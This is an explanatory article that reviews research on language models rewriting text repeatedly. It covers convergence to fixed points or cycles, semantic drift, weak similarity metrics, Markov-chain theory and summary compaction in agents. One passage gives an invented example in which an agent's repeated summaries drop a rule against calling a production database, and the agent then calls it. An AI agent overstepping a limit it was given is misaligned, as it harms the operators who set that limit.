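# Repeated machine revision of text: where it converges and what is lost

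## What does it mean for a model to revise text repeatedly?

In repeated machine revision, a language model rewrites a text, and then the same model or another one rewrites the result, over and over. A language model is a program that learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to an instruction; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Any single rewrite may be good, but it is an open question whether the text ever reaches a stable version and what it has lost by then.

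*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) followed one news sentence through a hundred rounds of translation from English into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, there was only one slab, and the car was damaged but not written off. By round ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 and the slab had become a large rock. By round fifty, the rock had hit the bus, the $50,000 had become compensation, and there was an explosion on the road. In the final version, a small car received the money.

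This example is worse than typical, because the translator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and Thai caused the fastest loss of facts among the six languages in the experiment. Still, every version is more or less ordinary English, so someone who has only the hundredth version cannot tell that the 50,000 was once the price of a car.

### How a model produces text

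A language model generates its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the instruction, the input text and the output so far. The program then draws the next token at random, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score ÷ temperature). The user or developer sets the temperature, which is a number.

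Suppose a model is choosing between two words, "begin" with a score of 2 and "start" with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "begin" has a 73 percent chance of being chosen. At 0.5 that rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. Lower temperatures therefore favour the most likely word, and higher ones give the others a better chance. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Changing one word early on alters the scores for all the words after it, so a small random choice can change the rest of the sentence.

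### Chains, fixed points and cycles

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) describe repeated revision precisely in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They keep the model, the prompt (the instruction it receives) and the decoding setting, such as the temperature, fixed. Together these make up a *revision operator*, for instance "GPT-4o-mini, told to rephrase the sentence, at temperature 0.7". Applying the operator to a text, and then to each new result, produces a sequence of texts called a *revision chain*, such as the lorry driver's hundred rounds.

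Each step receives only the prompt and the latest version. "Markovian" in the title refers to this lack of memory. Once the pound sign had dropped out of the lorry story, no later step could have restored it except by a lucky guess.

A *fixed point* is a text that the operator returns unchanged. A model with instructions to correct the spelling of "The meeting is on Tuesday" will ordinarily hand back the same five words. If later rounds still move a comma or swap "which" for "that", but do no more, the text is an *approximate fixed point*. A *cycle* is a small set of texts that the chain visits in turn. Geng and colleagues give a very plain one: at temperature zero Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rephrased "We begin with a prologue" as "We start with a prologue", then changed it back, and so on round after round. At that setting the same input should always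 yield the same output, so a chain that returns to an earlier text has to repeat everything that followed it. (In practice, Geng and colleagues caution, the hardware can introduce some variation.)

An *attractor* is a text, or a value of some property of text, toward which chains from many starting points move. If a 400-word letter of complaint and a 90-word one both end at around 150 words, 150 words is an attractor for length. A cycle or a fixed point can also be an attractor if other texts lead into it.

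*Drift* is change in meaning as measured against the original. A chain can drift far through a hundred almost invisible steps, as when a fine turns into compensation. The prologue cycle keeps changing at every step without moving further from the original. If we compared each version only with the one before, we would rank the prologue as the less stable of the two.

### Paraphrase, polish, translate, summarize

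What a chain of revisions can do depends heavily on the prompt. A request to paraphrase demands new wording, so a model that obeys it can never reach a fixed point. It must either keep finding new versions or return to an old one, and it can always return because a sentence is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the filibuster, the delaying tactic used in the United States Senate. The human author had written of 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition". By GPT-4o-mini's seventh paraphrase, the filibuster had become a "safeguard" against "dominating the minority". The eighth version used "protection" and "overpowering", and the ninth returned to "safeguard" and "dominating".

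Polishing is different because the right response to a good text may be to leave it alone. A prompt such as "correct any errors" allows this. "Make this better" technically does too, but it pushes the model toward changing something, so two prompts that are both called polishing can be quite different operators.

In round-trip translation, one round consists of two translations, into a second language and back, so details that the second language doesn't express can be lost. Thai nouns do not change form for the plural, which may be why the lorry's slabs had become a single slab by round two, although a model error would look the same.

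Summarizing always discards something. Repeated summaries shrink toward nothing if each must be half the length of the last, but without a length target they may stop shrinking once the text is short. The most important case in practice is a running summary that also takes in new material, because each pass must fit both old and recent details into limited space. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) calls the gradual loss of rare details in this process "summarization drift". In Du's invented example, a program is told on the first day of a job never to call a company's production database directly. The instruction survives the first summary but is gone by the third, and the program then calls the database. Du writes that the example mirrors reported problems with chatbots and coding assistants.

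### One text, many texts, and the model itself

The changes discussed so far happen to a single text, whereas *homogenization* happens across a collection, when texts by different writers become more alike after revision. For example, one reviewer calls a play "limp" and another calls it "half asleep", but after revision both reviews use "lacking energy". Neither kind of change implies the other. A thousand letters may each change a great deal and remain as varied as before if they change in different directions. The collection may also lose variety when each letter changes only slightly and keeps its facts, if all the changes are in the same direction.

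In both cases, the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same however often it rewrites a text. Model collapse, the loss of variety or quality in models trained on the output of earlier models, is a separate process in which the parameters do change.

### What the measures register and what they miss

The sentence "The committee estimates that the new tariff will raise consumer prices by roughly 1.5 percent over two years, with most of the increase falling on food" gives an estimate. Replacing "roughly" with "exactly" turns it into an implausibly precise forecast. An economist would object at once, but the common measures mostly would not detect the change.

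Edit distance is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the longer text. "Roughly" and "exactly" have seven letters each and share the last two, so changing one to the other takes five replacements. The sentence has 152 characters, so the distance is about 3 percent. Replacing "roughly" with "about" does no harm, but it takes six changes and so counts as a bigger revision. The length of the text also has a large effect. In the phrase "roughly 1.5 percent" alone, the same five replacements give a distance of 26 percent.

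Measures based on edit distance can also confuse a cycle with a fixed point. To detect cycles, Wang and colleagues average the distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, then subtract that average from one. A perfect two-text cycle scores 1, but so does a fixed point, where the text never changes. Distinguishing them requires comparing neighbouring versions too. Geng and colleagues use a stricter test and count a repeat only when two outputs are identical to the character. Under that rule, a chain that only moves commas is still producing new text.

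Embedding similarity is meant to get closer to meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that related texts receive similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The evidence on swapping "roughly" for "exactly" comes from similar changes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in "may" and "may very well", and they score 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Embeddings are little better at separating short texts. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" score 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 on the three embedding models in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025). Changing one adverb in a 26-word sentence should therefore leave the score very close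 to 1.

The score also wouldn't be much help if a rewrite changed the figure itself. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that 13 embedding models had an average accuracy of 0.54 on numerical details, where guessing would give 0.5. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) offers a likely reason. For 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers matched how alike they were as strings of characters more closely than how close they were in value.

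This weakness arises in training, where embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains. Opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. "Roughly" and "exactly", for example, both appear before numbers. Extra training on contrasting examples improved results on negation in that work, so the weakness can be reduced. But researchers still use ordinary embeddings to test meaning, and even to grade answers for correctness, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), which notes that the standard notion of similarity rests mainly on topic. Wang and colleagues used a small general-purpose embedding model to check that their paraphrases kept their meaning. Such a check is evidence that the topic survived, but the paraphrases could have lost the limits on a claim without much effect on the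 score.

Fact-by-fact checking works on a finer scale. FActScore, the version that Mohamed and colleagues used, splits a text into short separate claims and has a model decide whether a reference supports each one. They used the original document as the reference and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. This check should catch the bus and the explosion. But it only checks claims that appear in the rewrite, so a rewrite that drops half the document and invents nothing can get full marks. Splitting up the original instead, and looking for each of its claims in the rewrite, would expose the omission. The splitting may also remove the word at issue. For example, if the list of claims includes "prices will rise by 1.5 percent", the word "roughly" has been lost before any comparison begins.

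A model can also judge two whole texts side by side, but its judgment depends heavily on the prompt. If asked about changes in certainty, it has a fair chance of flagging "exactly". If asked whether the texts agree in substance, it is likely to answer yes. A judge closely related to the model that revised the text may also share that model's errors.

### Retelling before machines

Psychologists studied chains of this kind long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction, in which one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person did the same with that version, and so on. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that was strange to his English participants. The story became shorter and more coherent as it was retold, and one participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called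 "Ghosts". Once the story reached a conventional form, it changed little. Arguments tended to shrink to what Bartlett called "a bald expression of conventional opinion".

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an early version of ChatGPT on the same task, using 116 stories, each retold three times. ChatGPT shortened a story sharply the first time and then barely changed it. People shortened it gradually, and 55 to 60 percent of the words and concepts in each retelling were new. In one story, a lonely man keeps trying to talk politics with his neighbours, who use work as an excuse. The human chain ended with the man and his wife fighting over politics. ChatGPT's versions stayed much closer to the original, but in all three the neighbours decline "due to work", as if the excuse were the real reason.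 The comparison is not exact, because the people wrote from memory while ChatGPT had the text in its input. The analogy with Bartlett is limited for the same reason. Forgetting explains much of what his participants lost, but it cannot explain what a model drops from a text it has just been given in full.

### Where chains occur

Rewriting is one of the most common things people ask models to do. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the leading uses. Writing is the most common work-related use in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It accounts for 40 percent of work-related messages, according to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, and about two-thirds of those writing messages involve editing, critiquing or summarizing existing text. David Deming, a co-author of the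 study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) the examples of cutting 1,000 words to 800 and translating a text into Farsi. These figures count messages, and it is unknown how many of the texts had already been through a model.

There is less doubt that chains of revision occur in agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself, because they are part of the design. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task exceeds that limit. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation, describes the company's solution. When the record of the work reaches a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, the model writes a summary, the system drops everything before it, and work continues from the summary. The next time the record reaches the threshold, the model summarizes the first summary along with the newer work. The default prompt is an instruction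 to record anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no special mention of prohibitions or exact wording, though developers can substitute their own. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar function.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026), which argues for a rival method, reports that several widely used agent frameworks now summarize this way by default, and objects that nobody can detect the errors from the summary alone. Some designs revise far more often. MEM1, described in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), rewrites its entire memory at every turn, merging the old text with the latest observation and discarding whatever it treats as redundant. When the model misjudges what to keep, the mistake becomes part of the memory from which it writes all later versions.

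## Does repeated rewriting settle, cycle or keep changing?

Repeatedly rewritten text can settle, cycle or keep changing, sometimes with the same model. The outcome depends mainly on the instruction and on how randomly the program chooses words. A model that has to reword a text usually ends up alternating between two versions. If the instruction lets the model leave good sentences alone, the changes shrink to almost nothing within a few rounds. Random word choice weakens both patterns, and the model may still be producing new sentences after hundreds of rounds.

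Most of the evidence comes from three studies that appear to contradict one another. Wang and colleagues found cycles in which the text alternates between two versions. Geng and colleagues found that some chains of rewrites soon repeat themselves while others keep producing new text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found fixed points, where rewriting returns the text unchanged. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies used different instructions, methods of choosing words and tests for repetition.

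### Fifteen rounds of paraphrase

Wang and colleagues took 1,000 English sentences by human authors from ten collections, among them customer reviews, news and scientific writing. Eight models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, paraphrased every sentence 15 times in a row. In each round the model produced ten candidates at temperature 0.6, and the experimenters passed on the one with the highest probability. As a formula, their score for cycling, the 2-periodicity degree, is:

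τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T₁₅, T₁₃)] ÷ 13

T₃ is the text after the third round, and d is the edit distance, adjusted for length. A chain of M rounds allows M − 2 such comparisons, which is why there are 13. The score does not use the human original, T₀.

In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. Model size made no consistent difference, since Llama-3-8B scored 0.72, well above the larger Llama-3-70B. A direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68 on average, and if versions two rounds apart differed by that much, the score would be only 0.32.

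One paragraph in the paper's appendix illustrates the cycle. Its human author praises Australia for "an honest days pay for an honest days work". In the model's first, third, fifth and seventh versions, this is "fair compensation", the unions have a "presence" and the landscapes are "stunning". In the second, fourth and sixth, it is "fair pay", the unions have an "influence" and the landscapes are "breathtaking". No two versions are identical, because other phrases change at different times. A text's meaning can also move in one direction while its vocabulary cycles. The last sentence of the original calls Australia the best country in the world. By the third round the model had softened this to "one of the finest places", and the original claim did not return to the last sentence in the next four rounds.

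Wang and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict each version from the one before or after it. At first, predicting the earlier text from the later one was much harder than the reverse. This gap closed over the rounds until both directions were about equally easy, as one would expect if the chain were going back and forth along the same path.

### What a high score can mean

A high τ does not establish a cycle, since a fixed point also scores 1 and slow, steady change also raises the score. If a model replaced a different 5 percent of the text in each round and never restored earlier wording, versions two rounds apart would differ by about 10 percent and the chain would score 0.90, higher than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for cycles in a grid that compares every version with every other. For paraphrase, the grid looks like a chessboard because even-numbered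 versions resemble one another, as do odd-numbered ones, while consecutive versions differ more. Neither a fixed point nor steady drift would produce that pattern.

They argue, less convincingly, that cycles also arise in other tasks whenever the task is invertible, meaning that a model can plausibly get the input back from the output. On whole paragraphs, the scores were 0.80 for paraphrase, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translation between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. But the translation chain alternates between English and Chinese because the experimenters alternate the instruction. Comparing versions two steps apart therefore means comparing English with English, and a high score shows only that the English text changes little in a round trip. If we count the round trip as one step, as is usual for translation chains,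 the result is closer to a fixed point than to a cycle. The same objection applies to switching styles. For polishing, a score of 0.86 is consistent with a cycle, a fixed point or a long series of small edits.

### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to break the chains' cycles. Neither picking one of four differently worded prompts at random in each round nor switching among four models worked. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and above 1.5 the output became nonsense. A longer prompt asking for diverse vocabulary and varied sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67, still about twice the 0.32 that independent paraphrases would give.

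They also altered 5 percent of the text at the end of every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 for unaltered chains to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Some of this drop may come from the edits themselves, since two versions with different random edits will not match even if the model behaves the same way. Still, the small effect of synonyms fits their observation that after the first round the models mostly exchange one synonym for another, so a model can easily undo one more substitution.

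Giving the model more history lengthened the cycle but did not end it. When the prompt contained both the current text and the previous one, and the model had to write something different from each, the chains settled into cycles of three texts. After writing A and B, the model must write C. It must then avoid only B and C, so it can return to A, which is no longer in the prompt.

Passing on the least likely of the ten candidates did weaken the cycle, but the text strayed further from its original meaning. A random choice also weakened the cycle and changed the meaning less, so Wang and colleagues recommend that. Their main experiment was therefore biased towards convergence, because always passing on the likeliest of ten candidates removes much of the randomness that a temperature of 0.6 would otherwise introduce. Someone who asks a chatbot for one paraphrase after another gets only one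 candidate each time, so they should see a weaker cycle than the main scores suggest.

### Single draws, for fifty and five hundred rounds

Geng and colleagues took the first sentence of 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had four models rephrase each sentence over 50 successive rounds, drawing one output per round. At temperature zero, the chains typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle after a few rounds. At temperature 0.7, they produced many more distinct sentences. GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 distinct sentences in 50 rounds for the scripts and book summaries, and 31 for the news, so roughly half of its outputs exactly repeated an earlier sentence from the same chain.

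The models differed greatly, which the average does not show. At temperature 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B was still switching between "begin" and "start" in the prologue sentence at round 50, just as it had at temperature zero. Llama-3.1-8B kept expanding the same sentence, from five words to 36 by round 50. By round three the prologue "establishes the backdrop for the story", and by round 50 the sentence included references to "essential background information" and events that unfold "in a logical and coherent way". At temperature zero, Llama had only alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

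Longer sentences offer more places to make a change, and in some tests they produced more variants. For GPT-4o-mini on book summaries, with sampling, the correlation between the length of the first sentence and the number of distinct outputs was 0.64, and each extra word went with about one more distinct output over the 50 rounds. For film scripts the relationship was much weaker, and with some models it was absent.

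Fifty rounds could be too few for a sampled chain to settle, so Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500. Between rounds 451 and 500, 66 to 76 percent of the chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one sentence that had never appeared before. Only 5 to 11 percent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. But new sentences did become rarer. The average film-script chain had 24 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 104 after 500, which is about one new sentence every two rounds at first and one every five or six rounds after that. The news chains slowed from about six new sentences in ten rounds to three.

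In the first 250 rounds, a typical chain had a core of about ten sentences that it visited at least five times each. From these visits, Geng and colleagues estimated that the chain would be outside its core 26 to 38 percent of the time in the long run. A sampled chain therefore mostly revisits a few sentences and occasionally finds a new one. But the core is unstable. The estimated long-run frequencies predicted the second half of a chain slightly worse than the plain frequencies from the first half did, and the team concludes that the chains had not settled into a steady pattern even after 500 rounds.

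This is compatible with the cycles Wang and colleagues report, because only exact repeats count here. For example, a chain might alternate between "fair pay" and "fair compensation" versions, with a slightly different adjective each time. That is a cycle of two by edit distance, but it never repeats by exact matching.

Mixing operators had similar effects in both studies. When Geng and colleagues alternated prompts, or alternated GPT-4o-mini with a 2026 DeepSeek model, the number of distinct sentences rose, but some sentences still recurred. Results differed little between their two rephrasing prompts, only one of which explicitly said to preserve all meaning. They depended far more on whether the program sampled each word or took the most likely one.

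### Paragraphs repeat in pieces

Geng and colleagues ran 450 paragraphs through 50 rounds of rewriting with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.7 and found that whole paragraphs seldom repeated. This is partly because a paragraph repeats only when all its sentences repeat in the same round. If a paragraph has six sentences, and each independently has an even chance of matching its form of two rounds earlier, all six will match only once in 64 tries on average.

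Individual sentences often repeated, though. "I don't think so." and "Hooray for best friends!" each appeared in all 50 versions of their paragraphs, and "Suddenly, the ghost appears." occurred 41 times. Over the 50 rounds, the chains still produced about 27 distinct sentences for every sentence in an original book summary, compared with 24 for the news and 20 for the scripts. Some parts of the text stopped changing at once and others never did, but a comparison of whole paragraphs would show only that the text kept changing.

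### Variety can rise or fall

Geng and colleagues show that repeated rewriting with sampling does not necessarily reduce variety, even in the long run. They measure variety by entropy, H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of finding sentence s. Entropy is zero when only one sentence is possible and highest when all are equally likely.

The same mathematics covers rewriting that raises entropy and rewriting that lowers it. Suppose only two sentences exist, one with "begin" and one with "start". If an operator chooses between them by tossing a coin, whatever the input, and the first input is certain to be "begin", the entropy rises from zero to one bit in a single round. If another operator always returns "start" and is given a collection with equal numbers of both sentences, the entropy falls from one bit to zero.

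Rewriting can never reduce entropy if the operator is "doubly stochastic", meaning that for every sentence, the probabilities of reaching it from each possible input add up to exactly one. The coin toss meets this condition. A language model does not, because many different inputs lead to the same few outputs. Variety may therefore rise or fall, depending on the operator and the starting texts. Sampled paraphrases of a single sentence can only add variety, because there is none at the start, but a varied collection can lose a lot of it.

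### Polishing fifty abstracts

Wu and colleagues studied polishing by having GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ten times in a row. They prompted the model to act as an expert scientific editor and improve clarity and concision while preserving every claim and number. They ran the experiment once at temperature zero and once at the default temperature, with the model's reasoning mode off.

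The change in each round was measured as the edit distance between the new version and the previous one. A text counted as having reached an approximate fixed point when, in two successive rounds, less than 2 percent of its characters changed and its word count changed by less than 3 percent.

| | Temperature zero | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% |
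| Mean time to an exact fixed point, in rounds | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Abstracts that reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Mean time to an approximate fixed point, in rounds | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Abstracts with no change in the tenth round | 92% | 56% |
| Mean edit distance in the tenth round | 0.0003 | 0.0055 |

Fifteen abstracts from ICML 2020, well before ChatGPT's release, gave similar results at temperature zero. The model changed them slightly more in the first round, 7.6 percent compared with 5.9 percent for the 2025 abstracts, and took an average of 3.00 rounds to reach an exact fixed point.

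Wu and colleagues fitted a decay curve to the average edit distance, Δ, at default temperature: Δ ≈ 0.0585 × exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070, where t counts rounds from zero. Since exp(−0.923) is about 0.40, each round makes about 40 percent as much change as the one before, apart from a constant 0.7 percent. For an abstract of 1,200 characters, the curve gives about 79 character changes in the first round, 36 in the second and 19 in the third, before levelling off at about eight per round.

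The fit is very close (R² = 0.990, where 1 would be perfect), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The curve has three adjustable constants and only ten averages to match, so it would fit many series that fall quickly and then flatten out. It also describes the average change, which may not be typical of any single abstract. In the tenth round, 28 abstracts did not change, so the other 22 must have changed by about 1.25 percent on average to give the overall mean of 0.55 percent. The remainder in the curve therefore comes from a mixture of texts that have stopped changing and texts that have not.

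### How fixed is a fixed point?

At default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts (94 percent) reached an exact fixed point, meaning that they came back unchanged from at least one round, but only 28 (56 percent) came back unchanged from the last round. At least 19 abstracts therefore changed again after reaching a fixed point.

With random sampling, a model may return a text unchanged in one round and revise it in the next. In this experiment, a text reached an "exact fixed point" if the model returned it unchanged at least once in ten tries. A text with a 25 percent chance of coming back unchanged in each round would pass that test 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). GPT-5.5's abstracts were steadier than that by the end, but the 56 percent figure is a better guide to how many had stopped changing.

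In an example from Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translated a sentence into French and back. It returned "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions" round after round until the eleventh, when "mix" became "mixture". Two rounds later, the word was "mix" again.

All 50 abstracts reached an exact fixed point at temperature zero, but four of them changed in the tenth round, even though that setting should prevent changes after a fixed point. The cause is probably the small variation in output that remains in practice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in roughly 24 percent of runs from GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent from Llama-3.1-8B. These rates do not carry over to GPT-5.5 because the models and tasks differ, but a much lower rate would be enough to explain the four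 changed abstracts.

Wu and colleagues propose the approximate test as a practical stopping rule, ending the revision once the edits stay below the threshold. In a 1,200-character abstract, a 2 percent threshold is 24 characters, and replacing "roughly" with "exactly" changes only five, so a text can pass as stable while a word like that changes. The rule also never stops a chain that alternates between two versions differing by 10 percent, because every edit exceeds the threshold. Comparing each version with all the earlier ones would detect the cycle.

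### The judge's ratings

A text may stop changing without being good, so Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-zero run: the original, the first revision and the tenth. It chose the tenth revision in all ten cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, average scores rose from 4.0 to 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity, from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0 for concision, and from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0 for scientific style. Technical fidelity stayed at 5.0. The score for unnecessary change, where lower is better, rose from 1.0 to 1.5 to 1.6.

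The ratings are weak evidence that ten rounds of polishing improve an abstract, and weaker evidence that they preserve its meaning. They cover only ten abstracts and come from one automated judge, with no ratings by human experts. The pattern of the scores is also odd. At temperature zero, most abstracts settled so early that the last nine rounds together probably changed less text than the first round did. Yet concision gained 0.8 points over those nine rounds, against 0.3 in the first, and style gained 0.9 against 0.6. A few late edits could be unusually valuable, but a perfect 5.0 for every final abstract on clarity, concision and style looks more like a bias towards a familiar style or towards whichever version came last. The paper doesn't mention hiding the order of the versions from the judge.

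### Why paraphrase cycles and polishing stops

The most plausible explanation for the differing results is that a request to paraphrase rules out a fixed point by requiring a change, while the prompt for polishing abstracts did not require one. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to keep a sentence unchanged if it was "already optimal" and to avoid "unnecessary paraphrasing and synonym substitution". Paraphrase chains keep changing mostly because the model swaps synonyms, so a model told not to do this soon has nothing left to change. The polishing prompt that Wang and colleagues used was only "Please polish the following text". It gave the model no option to leave the text unchanged, which may be why they saw a cycle in that task.

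This is an inference. The two studies also differ in model, text length and subject, and any of these could contribute.

The best support comes from an experiment on computer code that changed only the instruction. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files five times at temperature zero. With the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability", the share of unchanged lines rose from 45 percent in the first round to 76, 86, 89 and finally 92 percent. Then they added the words "especially with respect to identifier naming". Identifiers are the names that programmers give to variables and functions, and another reasonable name is nearly always available. The model now kept renaming them, which affected about a fifth of the lines even in late rounds, and it often went back to names it had used before. A version of the prompt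 that emphasized comments mostly settled after the first round, so a specific request keeps the code changing only if the model can always satisfy it again.

However, small differences between two copies of a file led the model to different stable versions. Peitek and colleagues also had the model rewrite a copy of each file with the comments removed. The similarity between the code in the two copies, excluding comments, fell from 0.98 at the start to about 0.87 after five rounds, when each copy had almost stopped changing.

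Repeated rewriting can cycle even when the model is asked to make changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to mutate a short program in a toy language 300 times in succession and accepted every valid result. They ran 150 chains with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the request. In 71 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. Short cycles were common, and in one chain the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. Random mutation of the same programs, without a language model, produced about 270 distinct ones, so the toy language allowed much more variety.

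Demanding change does not always lead to a cycle, though. When asked for "exploratory modifications", Gemini produced an average of 269 distinct programs, as many as random mutation did. When asked for "minor but meaningful modifications", it produced an average of 52. Requests for a small change seem to keep the chain near its starting point, where fewer programs are available, so it soon repeats an earlier one. Gurkan and colleagues warn that a wording's effect is hard to predict, since prompts with nearly the same meaning sometimes gave very different results.

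The results also varied by model. Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning (working through a problem before answering) produced up to 301 counting the original, which means it never repeated itself. In both cases where the team compared a model with and without reasoning, the programs were more varied with reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because each combination of model and prompt was run once. Wu and colleagues switched reasoning off, and the models in Wang and colleagues' paraphrase experiment have no reasoning mode, so the cycles may be weaker in models that reason before they write.

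An instruction can also keep a chain changing by removing the details needed to return to an earlier text. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two chains of 50 rounds with a small DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one chain, the model made the sentence slightly more fluent each round. Measured by embedding similarity, its meaning stayed in one region from about round 20 on, at a similarity of about 0.75 to the original. In the other, the model summarized the sentence and then negated its main idea "in an abstract way" each round. This chain never settled, and its similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Plain negation would probably have produced a cycle, since negating a sentence twice restores it, but the abstract summary removes the details needed to recover the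 earlier sentence. One sentence and one model are not enough to establish a rule, and embeddings can't show whether the fluent chain stopped changing or cycled among close paraphrases.

The inference has exceptions even among the paraphrases. "Hooray for best friends!" came back unchanged 50 times under an instruction to rephrase, presumably because the model could satisfy the request by changing the rest of the paragraph. At temperature zero, Geng and colleagues also saw some single sentences reach fixed points, which would not happen if the model always followed the instruction to rephrase. An easy, direct test would be to delete the lines about optimal sentences and unnecessary synonyms from the prompt that Wu and colleagues used and run the same 50 abstracts again. If the inference is right, many of them should start to cycle.

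## Why does rewriting pull texts toward particular forms?

The instruction helps explain whether a revision chain can stop, but not what form the text moves toward. For example, no instruction asked GPT-4o-mini for "fair compensation" or told Llama-3.1-8B that a prologue needs "essential background information". A model can usually choose among many acceptable rewrites, and it is more likely to choose some than others. Each round applies that preference again, while the original text enters the chain only once. After enough rounds, a preference too slight to notice in a single rewrite can therefore outweigh the influence of the source.

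### How the starting point fades

Each step receives only the latest version of the text, so repeated revision by a fixed procedure is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

Suppose a sentence has only two possible versions, one with "begin" and one with "start". In each round, the operator changes "begin" to "start" 30 percent of the time and "start" to "begin" 10 percent of the time. If we run 1,000 chains from "begin", about 700 will have that word after one round, 520 after two and 308 after five. The number levels off at 250, because about 75 of those 250 chains then switch to "start" in each round and about 75 of the other 750 switch to "begin".

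These long-run proportions, 25 and 75 percent, are a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that the operator leaves unchanged. In symbols, π = πP, where π lists the probability of each text and P is the table of probabilities for moving from any text to any other. The proportions are stable even though each chain keeps switching words forever.

If all 1,000 chains initially contain "start" instead, about 231 have "begin" after five rounds. The gap between the two groups' counts of "begin" shrinks to 60 percent of its size in every round, so it has fallen from 1,000 to 78.

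The gap need not shrink this steadily for other operators, but a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that it cannot grow. Geng and colleagues apply it to rewriting in this form:

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

X and Y are the probability distributions over possible texts in two chains with different starting points, and XP and YP are those distributions one round later. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a text drawn from X gives, on average, that it came from X rather than Y. In the "begin" and "start" example, D falls from 1.49 bits after one round to 0.02 bits after five. Anyone who has the fifth version could produce a sixth by running the operator, so the sixth cannot contain evidence about the origin that the fifth lacks.

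The inequality applies to probabilities, so two particular texts may still become less similar by chance. The divergence can also stay the same. For example, if an operator always swaps "begin" and "start", anyone who knows the number of rounds can always work out the original word from the final one.

### When the starting point still matters

All starting points lead to the same stationary distribution only if the chain can eventually get from any text to any other and does not return to texts at fixed intervals. Geng and colleagues note that neither condition is certain to hold when a model does the rewriting.

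The swapping operator violates the second condition. A chain violates the first when it enters a text, or a group of texts, that it can never leave. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, call these "sinks". If there are several, the starting text affects which one the chain enters, so the chain permanently keeps a trace of its origin. For example, the abstracts that GPT-5.5 polished at temperature zero each reached their own fixed point, and further polishing would never turn one into another.

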